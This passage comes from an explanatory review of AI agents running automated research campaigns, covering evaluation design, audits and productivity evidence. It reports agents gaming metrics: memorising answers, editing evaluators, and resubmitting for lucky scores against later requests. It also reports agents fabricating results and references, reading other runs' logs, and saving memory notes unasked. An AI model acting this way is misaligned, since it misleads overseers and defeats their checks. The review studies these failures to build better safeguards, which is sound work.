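| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's method was better than Claude's at finding and dividing verses in the hidden recordings, averaging 0.085 against 0.121 (lower is better), although the researchers had expected it to transfer badly. Claude's best run matched Codex's best, so the averages differ mainly because Claude's runs were less consistent, and three runs each is a small sample.

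By total score, Claude Code appears to win, with an average of 0.121 against 0.251 for Codex. This reversal comes from a single recording, a non-recitation that the second Codex run accepted. That mistake outweighed everything else in the comparison because the hidden set had only two non-recitations, so accepting one adds 0.5 to the score. Getting the verses completely wrong in one of the other 105 recordings adds only about 0.01 to the detection error.

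The same two recordings distort other results in the paper. It reports that the gap between visible and hidden scores was 4.5 times as large for Codex as for Claude Code, but without the rejection error the ratio is about 1.2. It also reports that the best agent-built program beat the bot's old software by about ten times (0.079 against 0.760, where lower is better). The old software had accepted one of the two non-recitations. Without that mistake it scores 0.260, so the new program is about three times better. That is still a large improvement, although nobody had tuned the old software for this score. The new program has since replaced the old software in the bot.

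The results don't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. Codex may have stopped because the error reports no longer supplied answers to copy, because it knew that copied answers wouldn't help on the hidden set, or because of some combination of the changes. The paper acknowledges this but still credits "one paragraph of disclosure" in its conclusion. It suggests repeating the study with only the disclosure changed. Three more Codex runs with the other three changes but no disclosure would take at most three hours, and if the memorising came back, disclosure would have been necessary. A researcher who only wants to prevent memorising can make all four changes, since none of them takes much work.

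### Five rules and the incidents behind them

The paper ends with five design rules, each based on something that went wrong.

| Rule | Incident |
|---|---|
| Keep some evaluation data out of the loop, and have people score the final program on it | In the first study, the score couldn't distinguish a better method from memorised answers |
| Never put correct answers in the feedback | Codex copied the verse identifiers that the error reports printed |
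| Isolate each run by how the folders are set up, not by instruction | A Codex run used a shared git history to read earlier logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution |
| Check the agent's own tools for ways to carry information between runs | Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory, although nobody had asked it to |
| Report each part of the score, and write down predictions beforehand | Two recordings decided the total, and the researchers' prediction about Codex turned out to be wrong |

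Claude's notes had no effect because the researchers never reused a folder. They discarded the contaminated runs and repeated them, giving each run a new copy of the code with only one commit in its git history. The six runs of the first study had also shared a git history, so one agent could have read another's work. But copying from a Claude run wouldn't explain the memorised identifiers, since Claude's programs had none.

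### How often agents game the metric

Estimates of how often agents game their score range from zero to about half of all runs, depending on the model, the harness and what counts as gaming. Atinafu and Cohen gave agents three ordinary tasks (predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of film reviews) and let them edit every file, including the evaluator. They told the agents only to improve the score. The agents changed the evaluation code in half of the runs, but never tried to read the test data during training.

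When the harness computed the score with a protected copy of the evaluator, none of these edits affected the result, though the median run took 25 to 31 per cent longer. A harness needs to block access to the test data as well as protect the evaluator. In separate tests with scripted attacks, the first measure didn't stop changes to the evaluator, and the second didn't stop a program from training on the test data.

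The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence about current agents. It comes from small open models, and the study counted any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt. The rate was 50 per cent with each model, and each of two agent designs accounted for half the runs, so one design may have made nearly all the attempts.

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tests whether agents can improve the published results of 48 machine-learning papers, starting from the papers' own code. Automated checks looked for signs of gaming, such as scores typed into the code, missing model files and logs with no record of training. When the models ran in a simple harness, the checks flagged 33 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 48 per cent of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the figures were 11 and 9 per cent. When the models ran in a harness that searches a tree of solutions and reviews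 its own failures, the checks flagged no runs of either model.

The second harness may have reduced gaming by helping agents find real improvements more often, which would leave them less reason to cheat. That could explain the result for GPT-5, whose success rate more than tripled in the six-hour runs, but not the result for Claude in the twelve-hour runs, where the gaming rate fell from 48 per cent to zero even though the success rate fell slightly, from 22.9 to 19.8 per cent. Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which part of the harness made the difference. They also built the better harness themselves, and they didn't measure how often their checks miss gaming or raise false alarms. Both models date from 2025. Still, the results suggest that the gaming rate depends on both the model and the harness, so a rate measured with one harness may not hold for another.

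### Gaming that an expert missed

In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, analysed the logs of its own campaigns. In each campaign, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. A harness scored each submission on a held-out metric and posted the result to a shared leaderboard.

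One task was to teach a model groups of linked concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the logs showed that one agent had decided the differences between its best scores were mostly noise, then submitted near-copies of one configuration more than ten times in a row to try for a lucky result. This was a good strategy because the final ranking used each agent's best score. Ranking the finalists on fresh runs would have removed the incentive to do this.

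The team found this with a "check-in", in which they copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. Another model rates how closely the stated goal and the agent's behaviour match what the researcher wants. The agent admitted that it was sampling for the best score and would have stopped much earlier without the leaderboard. An agent could lie in a check-in, as the team warns, and the question about competition is leading. A low rating is therefore most useful for deciding which part of the log to read.

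Another campaign, in which agents collected evidence for a blog post arguing a position chosen in advance, went much worse. Language models judged the post, and the agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. The team asked for new ideas, changed the scoring weights and supplied a person's draft, but the agents went back to resubmitting each time. They still had their original instruction to maximise the score, and they followed it over the later requests. The team suspects that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged the resubmitting.

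When the team repeated the campaign with another model, the agents did the same thing, and the researcher dismissed the whole run. This time the researcher was too pessimistic, because check-ins showed periods of real work. In one, an agent restarted with a fresh context and began collecting data from an online forum, but it returned to chasing the score after losing first place. So people can misjudge a long log in either direction, and the team suspects that researchers who ask an AI to analyse the log tend to look for what they already expect.

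In the team's most successful campaign, the first submissions reached the metric's maximum, so it stopped being useful almost at once. The agents then devised harder tests and found a method that the team judged correct and useful. The same thing happened in a repeat run. This was only one task, and a researcher can't count on agents to replace a bad metric with a good one.

### Reports that the files don't support

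In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer-science papers, from the first idea to the final text. The team compared reviews based on the paper alone with reviews by agents that could also read the code, logs and results. Two of the researchers then checked each paper against its files.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
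|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or settings didn't match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

The reviewer that read only the papers barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones. It scored the accepted papers just 0.25 points higher, while human reviewers put them 1.52 points apart. It rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as ordinary human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which averaged 5.42, but that is weak evidence of their quality.

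The files revealed faults that readers could not have found from the papers alone. One paper by Claude Code reported results on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. In a paper by Kimi Code, the "measurements" were random numbers that the code generated around values chosen in advance. Codex had the fewest mismatches between paper and files, partly because it attempted less. Zhang and colleagues judged the experiments too small in 41 per cent of Codex's papers, compared with 26 per cent of Claude Code's.

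The drop in scores is weaker evidence than these mismatches. The reviews with file access came from different reviewers, whose average scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.7, so some of the drop may reflect who was reviewing. The mismatch rates don't have this problem, because they only measure whether the numbers in a paper agree with the results file.

A result can also be reproducible when its description is false. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 code repositories from AutoSOTA, each with a report by the agents that wrote the code. In 28, the report didn't match the code on something important, most often because the code used a different method from the one described. The reported number could be reproduced in 33 repositories, including eight of the 28 with false descriptions, so someone who only reran the code would have missed the problem in those eight.

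### An order for the review

These cases suggest five steps for reviewing a campaign's result, starting with those that need no new runs.

1. **Read the change, not only the score.** The reviewer compares the final code with the starting code and asks why each change should help on new data. It makes sense to begin with the latest changes, because Codex did most of its memorising after the main method was in place. The agent's list of unsolved failures is worth reading too. In the recitation study, both agents listed the same recording as a probable labelling error, and a person confirmed that the label was wrong.

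2. **Look for constants tied to single examples.** These include identifiers, file names, exact lengths and long pieces of quoted text. A useful test is whether someone could have known the constant without seeing the evaluation data. Some chapters of the Quran open with one of 14 fixed combinations of letters, so a program may reasonably list them. A garbled transcript paired with its answer fails the test. If the purpose of a constant is unclear, the reviewer can delete it and rescore the program. If only one example changes, the constant is probably a memorised answer.

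3. **Recompute the headline number.** The reviewer runs a clean copy of the evaluator on the saved predictions and looks at each part of the score separately. This takes minutes and exposes an altered evaluator or a number typed in by hand. Results that are too regular are also suspicious. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a judge caught an agent that had invented results because it reported the same accuracy for every configuration, whereas real runs almost always differ a little.

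4. **Match each claim to a run.** Every sentence in the report that states a result should have a log entry, a version of the code and an output file behind it. The table below does this for an invented report on the speech model from the sample program file.

| Claim | What the files contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Error fell from 6.8 to 5.2 per cent" | Saved predictions that give 5.2 | Supported |
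| "Averaged over five seeds" | Three finished runs and two crashes | Wrong; the average covers three |
| "Most of the gain came from adding background noise" | No run of the final model without the noise | Untested |
| "Works for new speakers" | The same speakers in training and validation | Not measured |

5. **Test a case the metric never covered.** The recitation study had two hidden non-recitations. A program that wrongly accepts half of all such recordings would still reject both a quarter of the time. Someone could record 20 clips of conversation, music and street noise in an hour, and the same program would have about a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting them all.

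For the last step, the new cases should come from a different source. Wen and colleagues found that some of their agents had raised their scores on mathematics and code by exploiting patterns in how the datasets were built. These tricks also worked on the harder questions set aside to test generalisation, because those questions had the same patterns. The researchers had not predicted any of the tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

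### What a second agent can check

A second agent can do much of steps 2 to 4, since they consist mainly of searching files, running code and comparing numbers. Its access needs to be read-only so that it can't alter the evidence, and a person has to check what it flags. Shen and colleagues tested an auditing system that lists the claims in a report, finds the code for each one and reruns the experiments. Its accuracy figures imply that it flagged 39 of the 96 repositories for a mismatch between report and code. It was right about 23 of these and wrong about 16, and it missed five others that had a mismatch. Codex, given the same files and the same underlying model but no such procedure, flagged 66 repositories and was right about 19. Having the agent work through a list of claims therefore seems to save the human reviewer a lot of time on false alarms.

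The score also depends on which agent does the reviewing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Codex gave the 117 papers an average score of 2.9, while Kimi Code gave them 5.7. The agents differed greatly in strictness, though they didn't particularly favour their own work. It is safer to ask a reviewing agent for specific mismatches, with the file and line, than for an overall grade.

The reviewer should also work from written rules for what counts as a failure. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system that tests research claims by running the original code. It found a paper whose published code used a different setting from the one the paper stated. The system recorded this as inconclusive because nobody had decided beforehand whether such a difference would count against the claim.

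Checks can begin before the run. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the checks Anthropic used when agents searched for ways to reduce misbehaviour in models. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper on its method, without results, and the harness locked the text so that the agent couldn't change its explanation later. One monitoring agent read the code for forbidden data or outside models. Another compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the method if they differed or if the paper left out an important detail. The evaluator scored only code that had passed, and edited code had to be checked again. The code monitor ran on the same model as the agents it was checking, so it might overlook the same faults.

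Missing files limit any such audit. Shen and colleagues began with 188 repositories and had to exclude 92, mostly because the data or trained models were no longer available. A failed rerun also doesn't prove that a claim is false. In one case, the rerun scored lower than reported because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page.

Even with complete files, comparing a report with its code can't reveal a poor choice of question, an unfair baseline or a test that omits an important kind of case. An audit of the recitation program could confirm every number in its report without showing that two non-recitations are too few. Someone who knows how people will use the program still has to choose the cases for step 5 and decide whether the improvement is the one they wanted.

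## How researchers' time, skills and responsibility change

Agents take over coding and launching runs, but people still write the program file, watch the campaign and check the result. Whether researchers save time overall depends on how long the human tasks take. Most published figures measure something else, such as how much code people produce or how much faster they think they work.

### How much researchers use agents

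OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

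These figures measure activity, so an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them on a useful result. OpenAI also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing capacity had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

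Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers and research engineers, most of them in machine learning or neuroscience, how long they need to understand what an agent has done.

| Typical length of a run | Time to make sense of it |
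|---|---|
| 5 to 30 minutes | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 1 to 4 hours | Usually 1 to 2 hours |
| 2 to 8 hours | 1 to 2 hours, or more than 2 |
| 4 or 5 hours to more than 19 | More than 2 hours |

As runs get longer, the human time they require seems to grow more slowly than the agent time, so long runs make better use of a researcher's day than short ones. The shortest runs took longer to understand than to carry out. But these are the participants' rough estimates, and "more than 2 hours" could mean three hours or ten.

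All 12 participants had trouble finding out what the agent had decided and why. Suh and colleagues give the example of a researcher who comes back in the morning to 46 finished experiments. The agent has narrowed six model families to two and chosen a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers. Both decisions affect the conclusion, but a researcher who doesn't know about them won't think to ask. Some had built their own fixes, such as a file of research aims that the agent had to consult at every review.

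### Measured time and self-estimates

The best-known productivity trial is from early 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The tools behind that result are long out of date. METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include no change, ranging from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the first group and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the second.

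METR considers the follow-up unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken, which would be a bigger problem in a campaign lasting weeks. The trials covered ordinary software development, where nobody has to wait hours for a model to train.

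METR (2026) also estimated the time saved without asking anyone to give up AI. It took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, measured how long each person was active, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the measured time. METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of one person's work, such jobs made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time. Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

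Surveys show larger gains than the trials do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also checked the public work of two people who had claimed gains of at least tenfold and concluded that both had exaggerated.

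Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI increases their output have risen quickly. In 2025, they reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive. *When AI builds itself* reports that in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A randomised trial in which Anthropic gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code may provide firmer evidence about researchers, but the company hasn't published the results yet.

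### Code written and research completed

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what it implies for research. Kwa's simplest model is

U = M^β

where M is the growth in code output, β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in what each researcher achieves. If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

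The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and reading results. If every project needed fixed amounts of both, even instant coding would only double the number of projects researchers could complete, and so the amount of code they could use. Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code rules this out.

That inference depends on how much the code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the uncertainty was large. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise would be worth about 4.4, and U would fall to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code they hardly need, such as a tool someone at METR made to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions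 and the conclusion.

Progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher output to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output would speed up research only about 1.8-fold.

Much of the extra activity hasn't yet led to anything finished. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, 59 per cent said their week's tasks had produced "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Another 18 per cent mentioned the time spent verifying the agent's output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. Working with agents increased the mental load for 31 per cent of technical users and reduced it for 51 per cent.

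### What limits the overall gain

Suppose that coding and running experiments take 60 per cent of a researcher's working time on a project, and that agents make this part ten times faster. The rest takes as long as before. The gain is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s + c)

Here *p* is the share of the project's original time that agents speed up, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *c* is extra checking as a share of the original time. With *p* = 0.6, *s* = 10 and no extra checking, the project is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times faster. If extra checking takes a tenth of the original time, the speedup falls to 1 / 0.56, or about 1.8. These shares are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

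| Share spent coding and running | Ten times faster | Ten times faster, with extra checking | Instant, no extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

With a 60 per cent share, avoiding the extra checking would save slightly more time than making the agent infinitely fast. If the extra checking took 54 per cent of the original time, the researcher would save no time.

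To replace the assumptions with data, a team would need to know how people divided their time before they had agents. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with an agent, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. Those eight hours now cover what used to take 20, so the gain is 2.5. Without the agent, coding would have taken 16 of those 20 hours, or 80 per cent. The formula above also gives 2.5 with that share, but only 1.6 with the current share of 50 per cent. Using survey answers about how people spend their time now in the formula will therefore understate the gain.

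Teams should also record working hours separately from waiting time. An agent can save a researcher from having to watch a training run, but it doesn't make the GPUs faster. In Meta's search-ranking campaign, the median experiment still took about three and a half hours from submission to result. A project can therefore need half as much human work and still finish on the same date, unless the agent also runs experiments overnight or in parallel.

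The time spent on checking should include writing the program file, sorting out failed campaigns, and reviewing what colleagues' agents have produced. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* notes that its figures for time saved leave out the time spent on such reviews. The team can then divide the total hours by the number of results that passed a proper check, which measures output better than counting experiments or lines of code.

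Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude review every proposed change first. In a test on past changes, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. It therefore reduces the work for human reviewers but can't replace them yet.

### Amazon's eight engineer-weeks

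Chandran and colleagues estimate that agents saved Amazon about eight engineer-weeks across the two book-recommendation projects. They add up three amounts of engineer time: the equivalent of the failed runs in the expensive project, the equivalent of repeated tests of known failures, and the time engineers would have needed to run the 220 experiments by hand.

Including the failed runs in that total is questionable, because a run that crashes saves nobody any work. By this method, an agent that wasted more runs would appear to save more time. Eighteen per cent of 60 experiments is about 11 runs, or roughly 100 to 200 hours at 9 to 19 hours each. If Chandran and colleagues counted each hour of machine time as an hour of an engineer's time, the failed runs would account for two and a half to five of the eight weeks. They don't publish the conversion, so the real share may be much smaller.

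The 220 experiments include the failed ones, so the estimate for doing them all by hand already covers any crashes and repeated tests that engineers might have had. Adding a separate entry for these counts them twice. If the entry instead means the waste that the Code Fixer later prevented, it is a saving compared with a worse agent, not with engineers.

The estimate for the 220 experiments is probably too high as well, because engineers wouldn't have run them all. In the cheap project, about 35 per cent of the agent's experiments crashed, repeated earlier ones or made only trivial adjustments. A better estimate would take the time engineers would have needed to reach the same result and subtract the time people spent building the harness, writing program files and inspecting results between runs. Chandran and colleagues don't report those hours. The true saving could also be more than eight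 weeks, since engineers had already spent four weeks tuning the baseline that the agents beat.

### Whether researchers will need more skill or lose it

Li and colleagues, the engineers behind Meta's campaign, argue that agents change an engineer's role from "hypothesis executor" to "research director". The engineer now sets the objective, diagnoses failures and decides what to launch, which they say takes deeper expertise than before. Their interventions support this claim. In the first version of the system, the agent made eight failed attempts to tune the optimiser before an engineer redirected it to the architecture. Someone without experience of ranking models might have let it continue.

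*The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a project outside machine learning in which an agent designed a protocol that keeps copies of a database consistent across distant servers. In about 24 hours, for roughly $200, the agent produced one that was faster on average than the best existing protocols. Before the search, the researchers had corrected errors in the agent's notes on earlier papers. Afterwards, they found that the agent had sent requests twice over separate connections. The benchmark drew a random delay for each connection, so sending two copies gave the agent two chances at a short delay. The researchers removed the trick because the gain came from the way the benchmark simulated delays. They warn that a separate test set can miss such tricks if it relies on the same assumptions.

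The people in both projects were already experts, and they caught serious mistakes. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that only an expert can steer such an agent well, but neither project had a comparison group of beginners. The cases therefore don't show that the work needs more expertise than it used to.

The opposing worry is that researchers who stop running experiments will lose the judgement needed to check agents' work, and that new researchers will never gain it. Someone who has debugged fifty failed training runs may recognise a suspicious curve at once, and it isn't clear that reading an agent's summaries teaches the same skill. Anthropic describes a usual career path in which new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, then receive broader goals, and eventually decide which problems are worth solving. Agents now do much of the work in the first stage.

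The two positions are compatible, because Meta's argument is about engineers who learned their trade before agents, and the worry is mainly about their successors. If directing research takes more expertise, losing the usual way of acquiring it matters more.

The evidence on junior researchers is mostly indirect. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI attributes this to agents removing a bottleneck, which is probably right, but new researchers could also use those sessions to watch experienced ones track down faults. An Anthropic employee says that small requests for help used to keep people aware of each other's work, and that these requests now go to Claude. Another describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose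 these quotations, and neither company measured skill or compared junior staff with senior staff.

Human judgement may also matter less if agents develop good judgement of their own. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and the answer from a model from April 2026 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a bad choice, so the test doesn't show that models have better judgement in general.

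For now, it would be sensible for teams to have new researchers run at least one small project by hand before they supervise an agent. A team could then test them by planting a known fault, such as a leaked column, in the files of a finished campaign and seeing whether they find it. Comparing the test results of people with and without hands-on experience would also produce the evidence the debate lacks.

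### Credit, disclosure and responsibility

Li and colleagues argue that the credit for an agent's discoveries belongs to the people who built the loop, calibrated the objective and organised the agent's context. At Meta these people also ran the campaign, but elsewhere the two groups are often different. Taken literally, the rule would give Karpathy a share of the credit for every result that anyone gets with autoresearch. The rule also leaves out the researchers whose ideas the agent used. Several of Meta's architectural changes came from published work, and somebody has to trace and cite those ideas.

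Responsibility is simpler. It stays with the researchers, because an agent can't answer a reader's questions or correct a paper two years later. Li and colleagues call for explicit human accountability, and in their own disclosure they name the model, state that it generated the changes, and confirm that a human author verified every claim. For *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft, an agent wrote the first draft and the code behind all the quantitative results in the two main results sections. The authors state that the research questions, methods and interpretations are their own, and they take full responsibility for the content. They don't explain in their statement how they checked the code, which is what a reader would most need to know.

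When an agent runs the experiments, a useful disclosure would also include how many it ran, what it could edit, which data it could see, and when people intervened. Without the number of experiments, a reader can't judge how much of the best score might be luck.

In its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks authors how much computing each experiment took and whether the whole project used more than the paper reports, including failed experiments. This question matters more when agents do the work. Meta's campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours in total, with 1,252 completed runs and another 2,798 attempts that failed or had to be retried. Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they give a reason, as Li and colleagues do for reproducibility, access to code and data, and full reporting of statistical uncertainty. Readers can therefore see what is missing, but authors don't have to supply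 it. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything they submitted.

The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules for 2027 limit each person to five submissions and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so a careless paper can damage a reputation even if the conference rejects it. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. In November 2026 the public list held 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number. The limit hasn't prevented a surge, though there might have been even more papers without it.

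A video of the author explaining the work would reveal less about a machine-learning paper than about a mathematical proof. Someone who can explain a proof clearly probably understands why the theorem is true, but a training method can be explained clearly even when its score comes from leaked data. A machine-learning conference would therefore also need the logs and saved outputs. Reviewers could then pick one change that the agent kept and ask the author to explain on video what it does and which runs show that it helped.
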